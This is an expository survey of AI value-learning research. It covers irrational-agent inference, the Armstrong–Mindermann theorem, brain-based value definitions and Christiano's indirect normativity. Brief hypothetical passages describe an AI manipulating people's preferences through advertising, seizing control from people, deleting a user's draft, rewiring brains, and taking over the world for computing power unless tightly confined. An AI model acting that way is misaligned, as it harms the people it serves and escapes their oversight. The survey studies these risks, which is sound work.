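Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of ordinary people in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants knew that Alice or Beth had accurate information and had usually gone to the cafe before. They rated four explanations for the new route, and the highest ratings went to Alice giving in to temptation and Beth avoiding it. In the second, 71 participants saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into four categories. The three most common were also the model's top three, a modest success given that there were only four categories.

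The third experiment is the most interesting for value prediction. Fifty participants saw one person eat at the donut store twice and, after a detour like Beth's, at the cafe once. A simple count of choices favours donuts, and so does a model without temptation. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 27 of the 50 participants (54%) agreed. Such a narrow majority is weak evidence that people recognise when choices are misleading.

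These tests also measure the wrong thing if people misjudge one another. Agreement with human observers shows that the model infers preferences as they do, but nobody could check those inferences against what Alice really wanted, because she is fictional. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which mistakes to include. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an AI could infer about a person's values and decision rule together, without knowing what mistakes people make.

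They write π for the person's policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, R for the reward function, and p for the "planner", their term for a decision rule. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those values and that decision rule would do exactly what this person does.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any values, some decision rule produces that behaviour from those values. The proof uses a rule that ignores the values and outputs the behaviour. A mother who feeds her children every day might therefore want them to starve, if her decision rule ignores what she wants.

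An AI in this position can't guarantee a good result by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, under at least one reward function it hasn't ruled out, it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, even though that is how scientists choose among the infinitely many theories that fit their data. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three ways of splitting behaviour into values and a decision rule that are very simple by this measure but useless. The table applies them to Fred's request for box A.

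| Decision rule | Values | What this says about Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the values and behave like Fred | Everything scores 0 | He asks for box A but wants nothing |
| Do whatever scores highest right now | Whatever Fred does scores 1, everything else 0 | He wants to ask for box A, and is perfectly rational |
| Do whatever scores lowest right now | Whatever Fred does scores −1, everything else 0 | He hates asking for box A, and always does what he hates |

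A program can recover Fred's behaviour from any correct split by applying the rule to the values, so no correct split can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Each of these three adds only a line or two to that description and is therefore about as short as a split can be.

A fourth, more worrying split starts with the explanation any sensible observer would give, then reverses all of Fred's values and also the decision rule, so that he pursues the opposite of whatever he wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. The new explanation is only slightly longer than the sensible one, so an AI that judges explanations by their simplicity has almost no reason to prefer Fred's values to their opposite.

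Armstrong and Mindermann also think the sensible explanation is much longer than the useless ones. It has to specify how irrational Fred is in every situation, and real biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of irrationality also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answer to a well-known gambling puzzle is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture, but the reversed values are enough to make the case against relying on simplicity.

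The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would have to know the explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising slow programs, limiting the complexity of only one of the two parts, and requiring both parts to be similarly complex. None of these seems to remove the problem, although the last would rule out the three splits in the table.

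### Why a perfect copy is not enough

The theorem already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. No learned imitator comes close to that, and even a flawless one, like a perfected Centaur for one person, would provide only π. The builders could record what the copy did in a million new situations, but every rival explanation would predict those choices correctly.

Asking the copy what it values doesn't avoid the problem. Its answer is more behaviour, and the builders still have to assume something about how Fred's answers relate to his values, perhaps that he is honest and knows himself. That assumption seems reasonable if they ask whether he loves his children, but poor if they ask why he wants to kill Steve.

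A copy would still be very useful. Once the builders have decided that people judge better when they are rested and informed, they can rest and inform the copy and see how its choices change. But the choices alone don't show that the rested Fred is the one to trust. The workings of an emulated brain might provide evidence that can't be found in its behaviour, which is a separate argument for copying the brain.

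The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell when an AI is manipulating someone. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they love the products. The advertisements may have helped customers get what they wanted or overridden what they wanted, and the sales figures fit both readings. An AI that is even slightly unsure which is right may have an incentive to give people values that are easy to satisfy, since that would earn it a higher score. It might also take control away from people who are bad at pursuing their own goals, to pursue those goals for them.

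### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People infer one another's values all the time and often reach the same conclusions. If the theorem applies to them too, they must be relying on shared starting points as well as observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these starting points "normative assumptions". They include beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable attempt to get it. An AI would need some of these assumptions too, and its builders would have to supply them.

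Some researchers think the problem is easier than this suggests. Suppose we met intelligent aliens with their own values and biases, who cooperated fully with our attempts to understand them. Thousands of clever people working for generations would probably produce a satisfactory account of what the aliens wanted, and if so, an AI could presumably do the same. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone's values are unknowable, but it doesn't show that observation would be enough. The people studying the aliens would bring their own ideas of what a mistake looks like, and the aliens would correct them, so both sides would be supplying normative assumptions.

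A more fundamental objection is that people may not have one set of values that they pursue imperfectly. It would be odd to ask what a committee really wanted apart from its errors, because its members want different things. A person may be similar, with desires that compete, change over time and depend on which options are available. If so, dividing the person's choices into values and mistakes leaves something out, but a method that always returns a utility function will still return one.

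The builders would also get little feedback, since no later event shows whether an AI has divided someone's behaviour into values and mistakes correctly.

### Learning the mistakes from data

When inferring someone's values, assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work, as people usually do. An AI that assumed she was a hyperbolic discounter might conclude instead that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

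Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision rule from data instead of choosing one. This is impossible without any assumptions, so they made two modest ones. The first is that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The second is either that the AI knows what the person wants in some of those tasks, or that the person is reasonably competent.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated people who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Six kinds of demonstrator were perfect, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and another six were noisy versions of these. A neural network used 8,000 examples of their behaviour to learn how each kind planned. The researchers then inferred the rewards, planned a route using them, and measured how much of the maximum true reward that route earned.

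The table shows the results and how well each method predicted a perfect demonstrator's moves after the researchers rearranged the walls. In the fourth and fifth rows, the network learned the decision rule and the rewards in turn. For the fourth row, the researchers first trained the network to plan well.

| Method | Reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Reward earned, perfect demonstrator | Moves predicted, perfect demonstrator |
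|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy but unbiased planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the rule from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn rule and rewards, starting from competence | 85.0% | 86.2% | 62.8% |
| Learn rule and rewards, with no such start | −3.9% | −4.2% | 63.0% |
| Assume near-perfect planning, calculated exactly | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

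Learning the decision rule worked better on average than assuming one. A version that learned the rule and the rewards together, again starting from an assumption of competence, averaged 86.4%.

The fourth and fifth rows come close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem experimentally. The two methods predicted the demonstrator's moves equally well, but without the assumption of competence the inferred rewards were slightly worse than useless. The method in the last row was by far the worst at predicting moves but the best at finding what the perfect demonstrator wanted. Several moves were often equally good, so a method could infer the goal correctly and still predict the wrong move. Accuracy at predicting behaviour was therefore a poor basis for choosing between these methods.

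Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about their own approach. They think the benefit of learning the rule was much smaller than the loss from replacing exact calculation with a neural network, which was about 11 percentage points with the perfect demonstrator. That comparison favours exact calculation because its assumption about the demonstrator was nearly true. When the demonstrator planned perfectly but sometimes moved at random, the exact method earned only 8.7%, while both ways of learning the rule earned about 90%. However, all the demonstrators were simulated, and each made the same kind of mistake on every map, whereas real people probably make different mistakes in different situations.

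### When the model is nearly right

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters a lot whether a small error in the assumed decision rule leads to only a small error in the inferred values. Two groups of researchers have studied this and reached different conclusions.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, the AI's assumed decision rule can be arbitrarily close to the person's real one and the squared error in the inferred values can still exceed half its maximum. But the proof uses a contrived person who behaves as the AI expects except for a quirk at exactly the actions it happened to observe.

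Hong and colleagues then prove that, under certain assumptions, the average error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the assumed decision rule. The main assumption is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate shouldn't make them switch. They found a simple navigation problem where this assumption fails, but they think it holds for many natural biases.

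Their experiments support the optimistic result. In one set, simulated people crossed a grid in which 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some underestimated this risk and others cared too much about nearby rewards. The error in the inferred rewards grew without sudden jumps as people's behaviour differed more from what the AI assumed.

In another experiment, ten real people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate their recorded play and treated this imitator as the true human decision rule. They then gave the AI a series of models of the players, ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitator. The AI's estimate of what the players were trying to do improved steadily as the models became more like the imitator.

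This is encouraging, but the AI only had to infer a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. The researchers also knew the right answer, so they could move the model towards it. Someone modelling Fred's attitude to his own death wouldn't know which changes to the model were improvements.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in values. Scores of 0.001 and −0.001 for chocolate are very close but imply opposite preferences. Doubling every score is a large numerical change that alters no preferences. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 based on how two sets of values rank possible ways of behaving. At 0 the rankings are identical, and at 0.5 the two sets of values are almost unrelated.

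By this measure, a wrong value for b in the softmax rule does no harm, at least as long as b is positive. But if the AI is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the distance is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5. Small errors in the record of the person's behaviour also remove any guarantee, even when the decision rule is correct.

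The result about discounting has a fairly simple explanation. Suppose rewards shrink by a factor γ with each step of delay, and each situation s has some number Φ(s). On moving from s to a new situation s′, the person gains γΦ(s′) and loses Φ(s). After discounting, each gain cancels the next loss, so over a lifetime only the first loss remains, and nothing the person does can change it. Someone with these extra rewards therefore behaves exactly like someone without them, and an AI that assumes the discount factor γ treats the two people as equivalent.

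If the person's real discount factor is γ′, the cancellation is incomplete, and each new situation leaves a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a Φ of 1,000, the remainder is 10, which might be more than the person values anything else in their life. Nothing limits the size of Φ, so reducing the error in γ doesn't help. The error is also unlikely to be tiny, since researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal.

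These results are about what an AI can guarantee, and don't show that it will usually go badly wrong. The extra rewards in the example would be very odd for anyone to care about. The possible reward functions in Lunar Lander didn't include them, which is probably partly why Hong and colleagues found no catastrophes. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions an AI may consider could restore some guarantees, provided that the true one is still included. This is easy for a game, but for a whole human life it requires knowing in advance what sorts of things people value, which is a milder version of the problem with writing a list.

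### When mistakes help

An AI that knows which mistakes a person makes can sometimes learn more about what they want than it could if they made none. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give the example of a person who can go up for one reward or down for another but might fall into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they want more.

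The softmax rule has the same property. Someone who always picks the better drink shows only that they prefer tea, while someone with a known b of 1 who picks tea 80% of the time also shows how much they prefer it. A known b of −1 would be just as informative, because the AI could reverse the sign. Beth's detour also shows both that she wants to eat at the cafe and that donuts tempt her, whereas a person with perfect self-control would have walked straight past the donut store.

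All of this depends on knowing the bias. An AI that assumed the optimist was rational would infer that they cared far more about the reward, or far less about falling, than they do. Psychologists can measure some biases in experiments where they control what people are trying to achieve, for instance by paying them for correct answers. Shah and colleagues similarly used tasks with known rewards. These measurements should work reasonably well for predicting similar decisions about money, but it is much less clear that people make the same mistakes in a betting game as when they choose whether to have children.

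## Reading values from the workings of the brain

Researchers can't distinguish Fred's values from his mistakes by his choices alone, but evidence from inside his brain might make this possible. Suppose they had a file listing the state and connections of all his neurons, and a simulator that accurately predicted what he would do in any situation. A common objection is that neither contains a utility function. The file contains voltages and synapse strengths, and the simulator only calculates how they change.

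Programmers have a similar difficulty with code in which someone has replaced every name with random letters. They can run it one step at a time and watch one part send numbers to another, but they can't tell from this that the first part stores beliefs and the second stores preferences. The brain may not have a separate part for preferences. Preferences could instead be a property of many parts taken together, as average height is a property of a crowd.

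Some theorists answer that an AI needs only an exact definition of a person's values in terms of their brain, and can then estimate those values as it would estimate anything else. The online essay *Formal alignment* argues for starting with the definition because there is then an objective answer to whether maximising a goal would turn out well, however capable the system maximising it is. Critics reply that engineers can't use a definition that nobody knows how to apply.

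### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

MetaEthical.AI is one of the most detailed attempts at such a definition. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) compares it to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. Ku wrote MetaEthical.AI as a program in setlX, an obscure language based on set theory, and later described the steps in English in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019).

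The program starts with a causal model of the brain, which specifies how each state leads to the next and what would happen if something were different. It then looks for the "decision algorithm" that the brain best implements. This algorithm describes the same brain in terms of what the person believes, what they prefer and how they choose.

The description has to match the brain's steps as well as its final output. If s is a state of the brain, B gives the brain's next state, D gives the decision algorithm's next state, and f translates brain states into beliefs and preferences, the requirement is roughly

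f(B(s)) = D(f(s))

Suppose Fred sees someone move the diamond to box B. Simulating his brain forward and then translating the result into beliefs should show that Fred believes the diamond is in box B. Translating his earlier brain state into beliefs first, and then working out how someone with those beliefs would react to seeing the move, should give the same answer.

Many algorithms could meet this requirement, so Ku adds criteria. The algorithm should compress the brain's workings into a much shorter description, hold coherent probabilities, choose effective means to its goals, and explain as much of the brain as possible. Philosophers call part of this "charity", which means interpreting people as sensibly as the evidence allows.

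The next step concerns decisions about what to value and how to decide, which Ku calls higher-order decisions. Fred's conviction that hatred never justifies killing is a higher-order standard if he uses it to revise what he wants. The AI looks for the values Fred would reach if he made these decisions better by his own standards.

Ku first tried to extract the standards and apply them directly, but came to think that the brain is too messy for that. In the later version, the program simulates every way Fred could continue from his present state and combines the values of all the resulting Freds. A future Fred counts for more if he is likely to occur, if he has followed his own higher-order standards well, and if his values have not changed much for unrelated reasons. For example, a Fred who gives up his plan to kill Steve after realising that it comes from hatred would get much more weight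 than one who gives it up after a head injury that leaves him indifferent to everyone.

Finally, the program works out what Fred's concepts refer to. It starts with sensations, which refer only to themselves, and builds other concepts from them, such as "whatever causes this sensation and that one". Once the program has expressed everyone's values as preferences about events in the world, it combines them using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ranking.

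### Questions put to Ku

The scheme assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. One reader asked whether that meant whole-brain emulations of a few adults. Ku replied that she had imagined an oracle that knew the causal facts, but that emulations would probably do. An emulation alone would not be enough, though, because the program also has to calculate the brain's response to every possible input.

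The same reader expected some of the functions to require calculations that nobody knows how to do. Ku knew of only one, finding the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and said that an approximation could replace it. She admitted that the rest might take an astronomical number of steps. Only about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests, because ordinary computers can't run code written for an infinitely powerful one. She expected the remaining bugs to be minor, but a mistake in one of the harder procedures could easily go unnoticed.

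Other readers asked her how the program distinguishes a distortion from a value. What looks like a bias may be a matter of taste, and much of what makes people distinctive seems to come from what a theorist might call distortions. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in someone's values that their own higher-order standards don't govern. She doesn't believe in standards that apply to every possible agent, though she expects human standards to overlap a good deal because we share an evolutionary history.

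That deals with the worry about distinctiveness reasonably well, but less well with social pressure. A reader pointed out that people compete for status by displaying moral views, and that some of them would like to fix those views so that further reflection can't change them. Ku replied that status-seeking is one of the biases her method avoids, since it gives little weight to a desire unless the person's standards for reflection endorse it. Her reply assumes that those standards are free of such pressure. If Fred learned his standards from people he wanted to impress, it is hard to tell which of his values are his own and which come from the bias.

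Another question was whether a brain alone can determine what its owner wants. A thermostat's switch may work the same way whether it controls a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody can tell from the switch alone whether it will warm or cool the room. Ku answered that people, unlike very simple systems, reason about what causes their sensations, and that this reasoning gives their thoughts a meaning that doesn't depend on what is outside the brain. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals, but they mean different things to the person thinking about them.

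It is harder to say who would find the decision algorithm a good explanation of Fred's behavior. A being that could track every particle in Fred's head would predict him perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires. It would have no use for the compressed description unless someone told it to interpret Fred as people interpret one another. Ku holds that beliefs and desires are real as long as physical states play the right roles. Even so, the programmers have to specify those roles.

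One reader found a gap in the mathematics. A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether a person prefers the middle outcome or a gamble with a 50% chance each of the best and the worst. Ku agreed and said she would represent people's preferences as a ranking of gambles as well as outcomes.

The scheme also depends on a contested metaethical view, that people should value whatever their own deepest standards would endorse. In *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo (2025) oppose the broader strategy of drawing conclusions about what is right from a theory of what moral words refer to. Ku recognizes that an AI with the wrong metaethics could be dangerous, and would like it to check whether its programmed theory matches what people mean by "ought". She also says that other philosophers could replace parts of her theory and keep the rest. That is probably the best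 way to regard MetaEthical.AI, because it makes each disputed assumption clear enough to replace.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal values, wants to supply the missing assumptions by looking at how people think. He described the plan in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his research agenda.

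He begins with an evolutionary story he admits is inaccurate. The first animals acted on instinct and had no preferences, like baby turtles that crawl towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. Later animals could plan. Planning requires a model of the world and a way to rank outcomes, so they were the first with preferences. People later acquired models of themselves and one another, along with opinions about what they ought to prefer. Evolution never made all of this coherent, so our preferences are contradictory, changeable and often undefined.

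Armstrong concludes that preferences are in the models people use when they think. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to a film imagines the film with and without the friend, and judges one to be better. He calls this a partial preference, because the model covers a tiny part of the world and implies nothing about the rest. When what people say differs from what they model, as when a politician lies, or when what they do differs from it, Armstrong infers the preference from the model.

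An AI following the agenda would first identify these partial preferences and then combine them into a utility function. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic response, describes the combining as working down through levels. The AI starts with preferences about which preferences to have, and it updates its procedure after each level before moving down. For example, if Fred would rather not be ruled by hatred, that preference affects how much weight the AI gives to his wish to see Steve dead.

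Many people have no opinion about how to combine their preferences, so Armstrong provides defaults. The AI adds together preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. He thinks preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile, and the AI combines these in a way that avoids losing too much of any one.

Suppose someone wants to be both honest and kind. One way of living scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first by 10 to 8. Adding their square roots, which is one simple rule with the effect Armstrong wants, favours the second by 4 to about 3.2. No scan of the person's brain would show which rule is correct.

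Armstrong tries to write down as many of these choices as he can. He assumes that a judgement made within a mental model counts as a preference, that the AI should correct or discard preferences based on factual errors, that the process must always reach an answer, and that the result should stay fairly close to the person's starting point. The last assumption makes him wary of searching for values that are merely acceptable by their own standards, because someone could change almost beyond recognition before finding any. He aims for an adequate result instead of an ideal one. He thinks the whole approach has gone wrong if a small change to the procedure would lead to disaster.

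Critics ask how anyone could know that the finished utility function captured what the person cared about. If a person is a collection of atoms that has preferences only under a certain description, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong largely accepts this, which is why he talks about synthesising preferences rather than discovering them. But this also means the evidence may not favour either answer when two reasonable procedures give different ones.

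A different criticism applies to any method that ends with a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values can't be compared. Someone torn between caring for a parent and moving abroad for work may have no common scale for comparing the two, but Armstrong's defaults would still produce one.

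The more basic problem is that nobody knows how to find a partial preference in a brain. Armstrong considers this first stage the more important one, though he says people have stronger opinions about the second. For now, researchers would have to ask people what they were imagining, and people often revise their reasons to look good.

### Feelings as a record of value

Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) starts from how animals learn and relies on the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward and value. A reward is what the learner gets now, while the value of a situation is how much reward the learner can expect from it later. A kitchen with a full fridge offers a hungry person no immediate reward but has a high value.

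Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which we have previously received rewards, and that we come to value these concepts for their own sake. He thinks the brain records at least part of this value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a thought. There is some evidence that such feelings guide choices. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In another, Americans' feelings about nuclear power helped predict whether they supported it, even after accounting for their general worldview.

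Feelings also spread from one situation to another much as value does in a reinforcement learning program, which passes the value of a situation back to the situations that lead to it. A person who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when someone might suggest going there.

A test for young children shows how evidence about feelings could help an AI interpret choices. An experimenter offers a child a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and explains that the child will get the tray they *don't* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule. An AI that looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. If it could also detect that they like treats and were disappointed, it would realise that they had failed to control an impulse.

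Sotala describes an AI that would find out what a person experiences as rewarding, map their concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it could predict how the person would come to feel about it by modelling how much reward they would get from living with it. One danger is that the AI could get the highest score by rewiring the person's brain to enjoy everything. To prevent this, Sotala would have the AI also judge its own actions by the person's present values, so it wouldn't do the rewiring if they would object to it.

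### Wanting and liking

The brain seems to have more than one signal that could count as value. Sotala cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguished "liking", which is close to how good something tastes, from "wanting", which is closer to appetite or craving. The two depend on different neural processes, and some interventions suppress one but not the other. A person can therefore crave something without enjoying it, or the reverse.

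This evidence undermines any plan to read a person's values from a single signal in the brain. An AI that recorded what an addict wants might keep supplying the drug, while one that recorded what the addict likes might not. Neuroscience can distinguish the two signals but can't determine which the AI should serve. Sotala chooses liking because wanting without liking resembles an undesired compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture based on intuition.

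This conjecture is reasonable for addiction, but it doesn't help with the owner of the smart pantry, who presumably likes his Doritos. He objects to eating so many because of a judgement about how he wants to live. Liking also wouldn't explain someone who sits up all night with a dying parent, finds it miserable and wouldn't want to be anywhere else. Sotala could reply that the person feels good about the idea of being a good son or daughter, even if the night itself is miserable. If so, the AI has to decide whether a feeling about an idea outweighs a feeling about an experience.

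Both signals also vary with the state of the body. Rats usually dislike intensely salty food, but rats deprived of salt begin to want and like it. They want it even before they have tasted salt in their deprived state. An AI that scanned a rat with enough salt would record intensely salty food as something to avoid. To predict what the rat would value later, the AI would also need to know how the rat's brain recalculates values.

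Sotala acknowledges that the brain may contain several reinforcement learning systems, and that his theory doesn't yet explain why people act against their higher-order desires. The possibility of several systems is also a problem for Ku, whose criteria favour a coherent and effective decision-maker. If these systems compete for control of behaviour, the best single algorithm may be a compromise that describes none of them accurately.

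### A head start from other mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, want to use neuroscience more modestly, to give an AI a better first guess about human values that it can then improve by watching people. They don't expect to read a particular person's values from the brain.

The first guess about human values comes from affective neuroscience, which looks for emotions that all mammals share and the brain systems behind them. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, list seven such systems: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. They add a layer of human elaborations, such as storytelling, gift-giving and loyalty to a group, and then the results of thousands of years of thought and culture. They expect an AI that starts with this knowledge to need fewer examples and therefore make fewer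 harmful mistakes while it learns.

The head start may be even more useful for choosing between explanations that no number of examples could separate. Suppose an AI watching the mother who feeds her children every day initially thinks it 1,000 times more likely that she wants them to live than that she wants them to starve. With suitable decision rules, both explanations predict the feeding equally well. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of those two predictions, which is 1, so after ten thousand meals the AI still puts the odds at 1,000 to 1. It favors the right explanation only because of its initial odds.

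By the same arithmetic, a wrong starting point is dangerous because observation would never correct it. The science therefore needs to be sound, and the researchers themselves worry that it may not be. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) point out that attempts to repeat published experiments in several fields have failed surprisingly often. They propose identifying the findings that theories of human values most depend on and testing those again. By 2018 they were collecting suggestions for studies to repeat.

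One of the disputes they mention affects their own proposal. Some scientists think emotions come from ancient programs that evolution has preserved across species. Others, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, think people mostly construct their emotions through social inference, and Barrett doubts the methods behind much of the animal research. If she is right, the list of seven systems may reflect how researchers classify behaviour more than how brains work. A very general assumption, for example that parents usually want their children to live, would be reasonable either way. But it would draw little on neuroscience, and it wouldn't help with the questions people most need an AI to answer, such as whether a particular patient would want a ventilator.

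### How much the brain can settle

Brain evidence could considerably narrow the possible explanations of Fred's request for box A. If his request depends on one pattern of activity that tracks where he thinks the diamond is and another that tracks how much he wants it, that counts heavily against the theories that he wants nothing or only wants to say "box A". Those theories fit his behaviour but leave out the steps that produce it. Researchers could also change one pattern and see whether the other stays the same, which would help them tell a mistaken belief from an odd desire.

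The reversed explanation, in which Fred pursues whatever he is averse to, is harder to rule out, because relabelling his desires this way changes nothing about what his neurons do. His pleasure on opening the right box would favour the sensible explanation, but only if we assume that people tend to enjoy getting what they want. Ku's principle of charity is a more general assumption that also favours the sensible explanation. Hardly anyone would reject either assumption, so this ambiguity seems a small obstacle in practice, provided the builders remember to include the assumptions.

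Fred's plan to kill Steve is a harder case, because a perfect scan would show both his hatred and his wish to be free of it. Ku, Armstrong and Sotala could agree on everything in the scan and still disagree about what Fred values. Ku would favour whichever Fred's higher-order standards endorse, Armstrong would give priority, within limits, to Fred's preferences about his own preferences, and Sotala would look at how Fred feels about each.

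## Letting a simulated person deliberate

Ku, Armstrong and Sotala each use their own rule to choose between Fred's hatred of Steve and his wish to be free of it. Another approach is to let Fred choose. The builders simulate him, give the simulation a quiet place and a lot of time to think, and accept whatever it concludes. They don't have to know what values are or where in the brain to look for them, because working that out is part of the simulated Fred's job.

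### Christiano's construction

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned this idea into a goal for a powerful AI. The construction starts with a mathematical specification of one human, which takes everything the person has seen and heard so far and returns what they do next. A brain emulation would be one such specification. Christiano also described a way to get one without scanning anybody, by putting the person in a closed room, recording everything that goes in and comes out, and taking the simplest program that reproduces the record.

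The next step is to place this model in a virtual environment with an extremely powerful computer. The simulated person can use the computer to do research, improve their own thinking or build AI systems to help them. They reflect for a long time, perhaps centuries, and then output an answer that defines the AI's utility.

The answer only has to define a number. The simulated person could write a formula for how well things go in the real world, including the effects of the AI's actions. The AI can't rewrite the formula, but its actions affect the formula's value, which the AI tries to maximize.

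Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. When he announced it on LessWrong, he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal would at least let them make precise objections. He also thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone with more time.

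One reader thought living people should work out what to aim for, with computers to help them, and compared Christiano's proposal to tackling global warming by first founding a lunar colony to study it. The comparison would be fair if somebody had to build the simulation, but Christiano's AI only has to reason about what would happen if somebody did.

### Predicting the answer without running the program

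*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares the construction to a mathematical definition such as the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could ever count these primes, but mathematicians can estimate how many there are, because a formula for roughly how common primes are implies that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime.

An AI could reason about the simulated Fred in a similar way. It might be confident that he won't conclude that everybody should die, and fairly confident that he would want the AI to avoid irreversible mistakes and listen to living people in the meantime. Christiano hoped that if humans can reason about what this process would output, an equally intelligent AI could too, partly by watching people and asking them questions.

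Tamsin Leake, who later designed a successor to the construction, makes the same point with a more everyday example in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. Computing the whole history of the universe would show whether a colleague is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. That calculation is absurdly long, but anyone who knows the colleague can make a good guess. Leake adds that an AI could ask people for their guesses, so its own should be at least as good.

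The AI can most easily guess conclusions that most people would already accept. If two centuries of thought would lead Fred to a surprising conclusion, the AI has much less evidence from which to predict it, so the method is weakest in the cases where deliberation would add the most.

An AI that wants a better estimate has a reason to acquire more computers, and one reader worried that it might use up the universe to calculate the answer. In Christiano's version, an AI that understood its goal even roughly should expect the simulated Fred to disapprove of this. Leake's AI cares only about giving a high-scoring answer to a mathematical problem, and Leake agrees that it would take over the world for computing power if it could act freely. Leake's plan therefore depends on confining the AI so strictly that it can affect the world only through its answer.

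### Illustration: the cost of 200 years of thought

Suppose the builders decided to run the program instead of guessing. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is near the low end of the estimates for emulating a human brain, 200 subjective years would take

10¹⁸ × 200 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations.

The largest AI training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations by public estimates, so one deliberation would use about as much computing as twelve of them. Companies rarely publish these figures, and later runs are probably larger. If a faithful emulation needed 10²² operations a second, one deliberation would take 10,000 times as much computing.

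Running the emulation faster would shorten the wait but leave the total computation unchanged. Hardware 1,000 times as fast would finish 200 years of thought in 73 days. These figures also leave out the powerful computer in Fred's virtual environment, which could easily need more computation than Fred does. An AI could probably only ever reason about the full construction rather than run it.

### Moving the deliberation into the real world

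*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, discusses how to get an AI to report what it knows. It also defines the AI's utility differently. Today's Fred can't evaluate a complicated plan for the next century, so he chooses a possible, slightly later version of himself whose judgement he would trust more. That Fred chooses a still later one, and so on, until the last Fred in the chain evaluates the plan.

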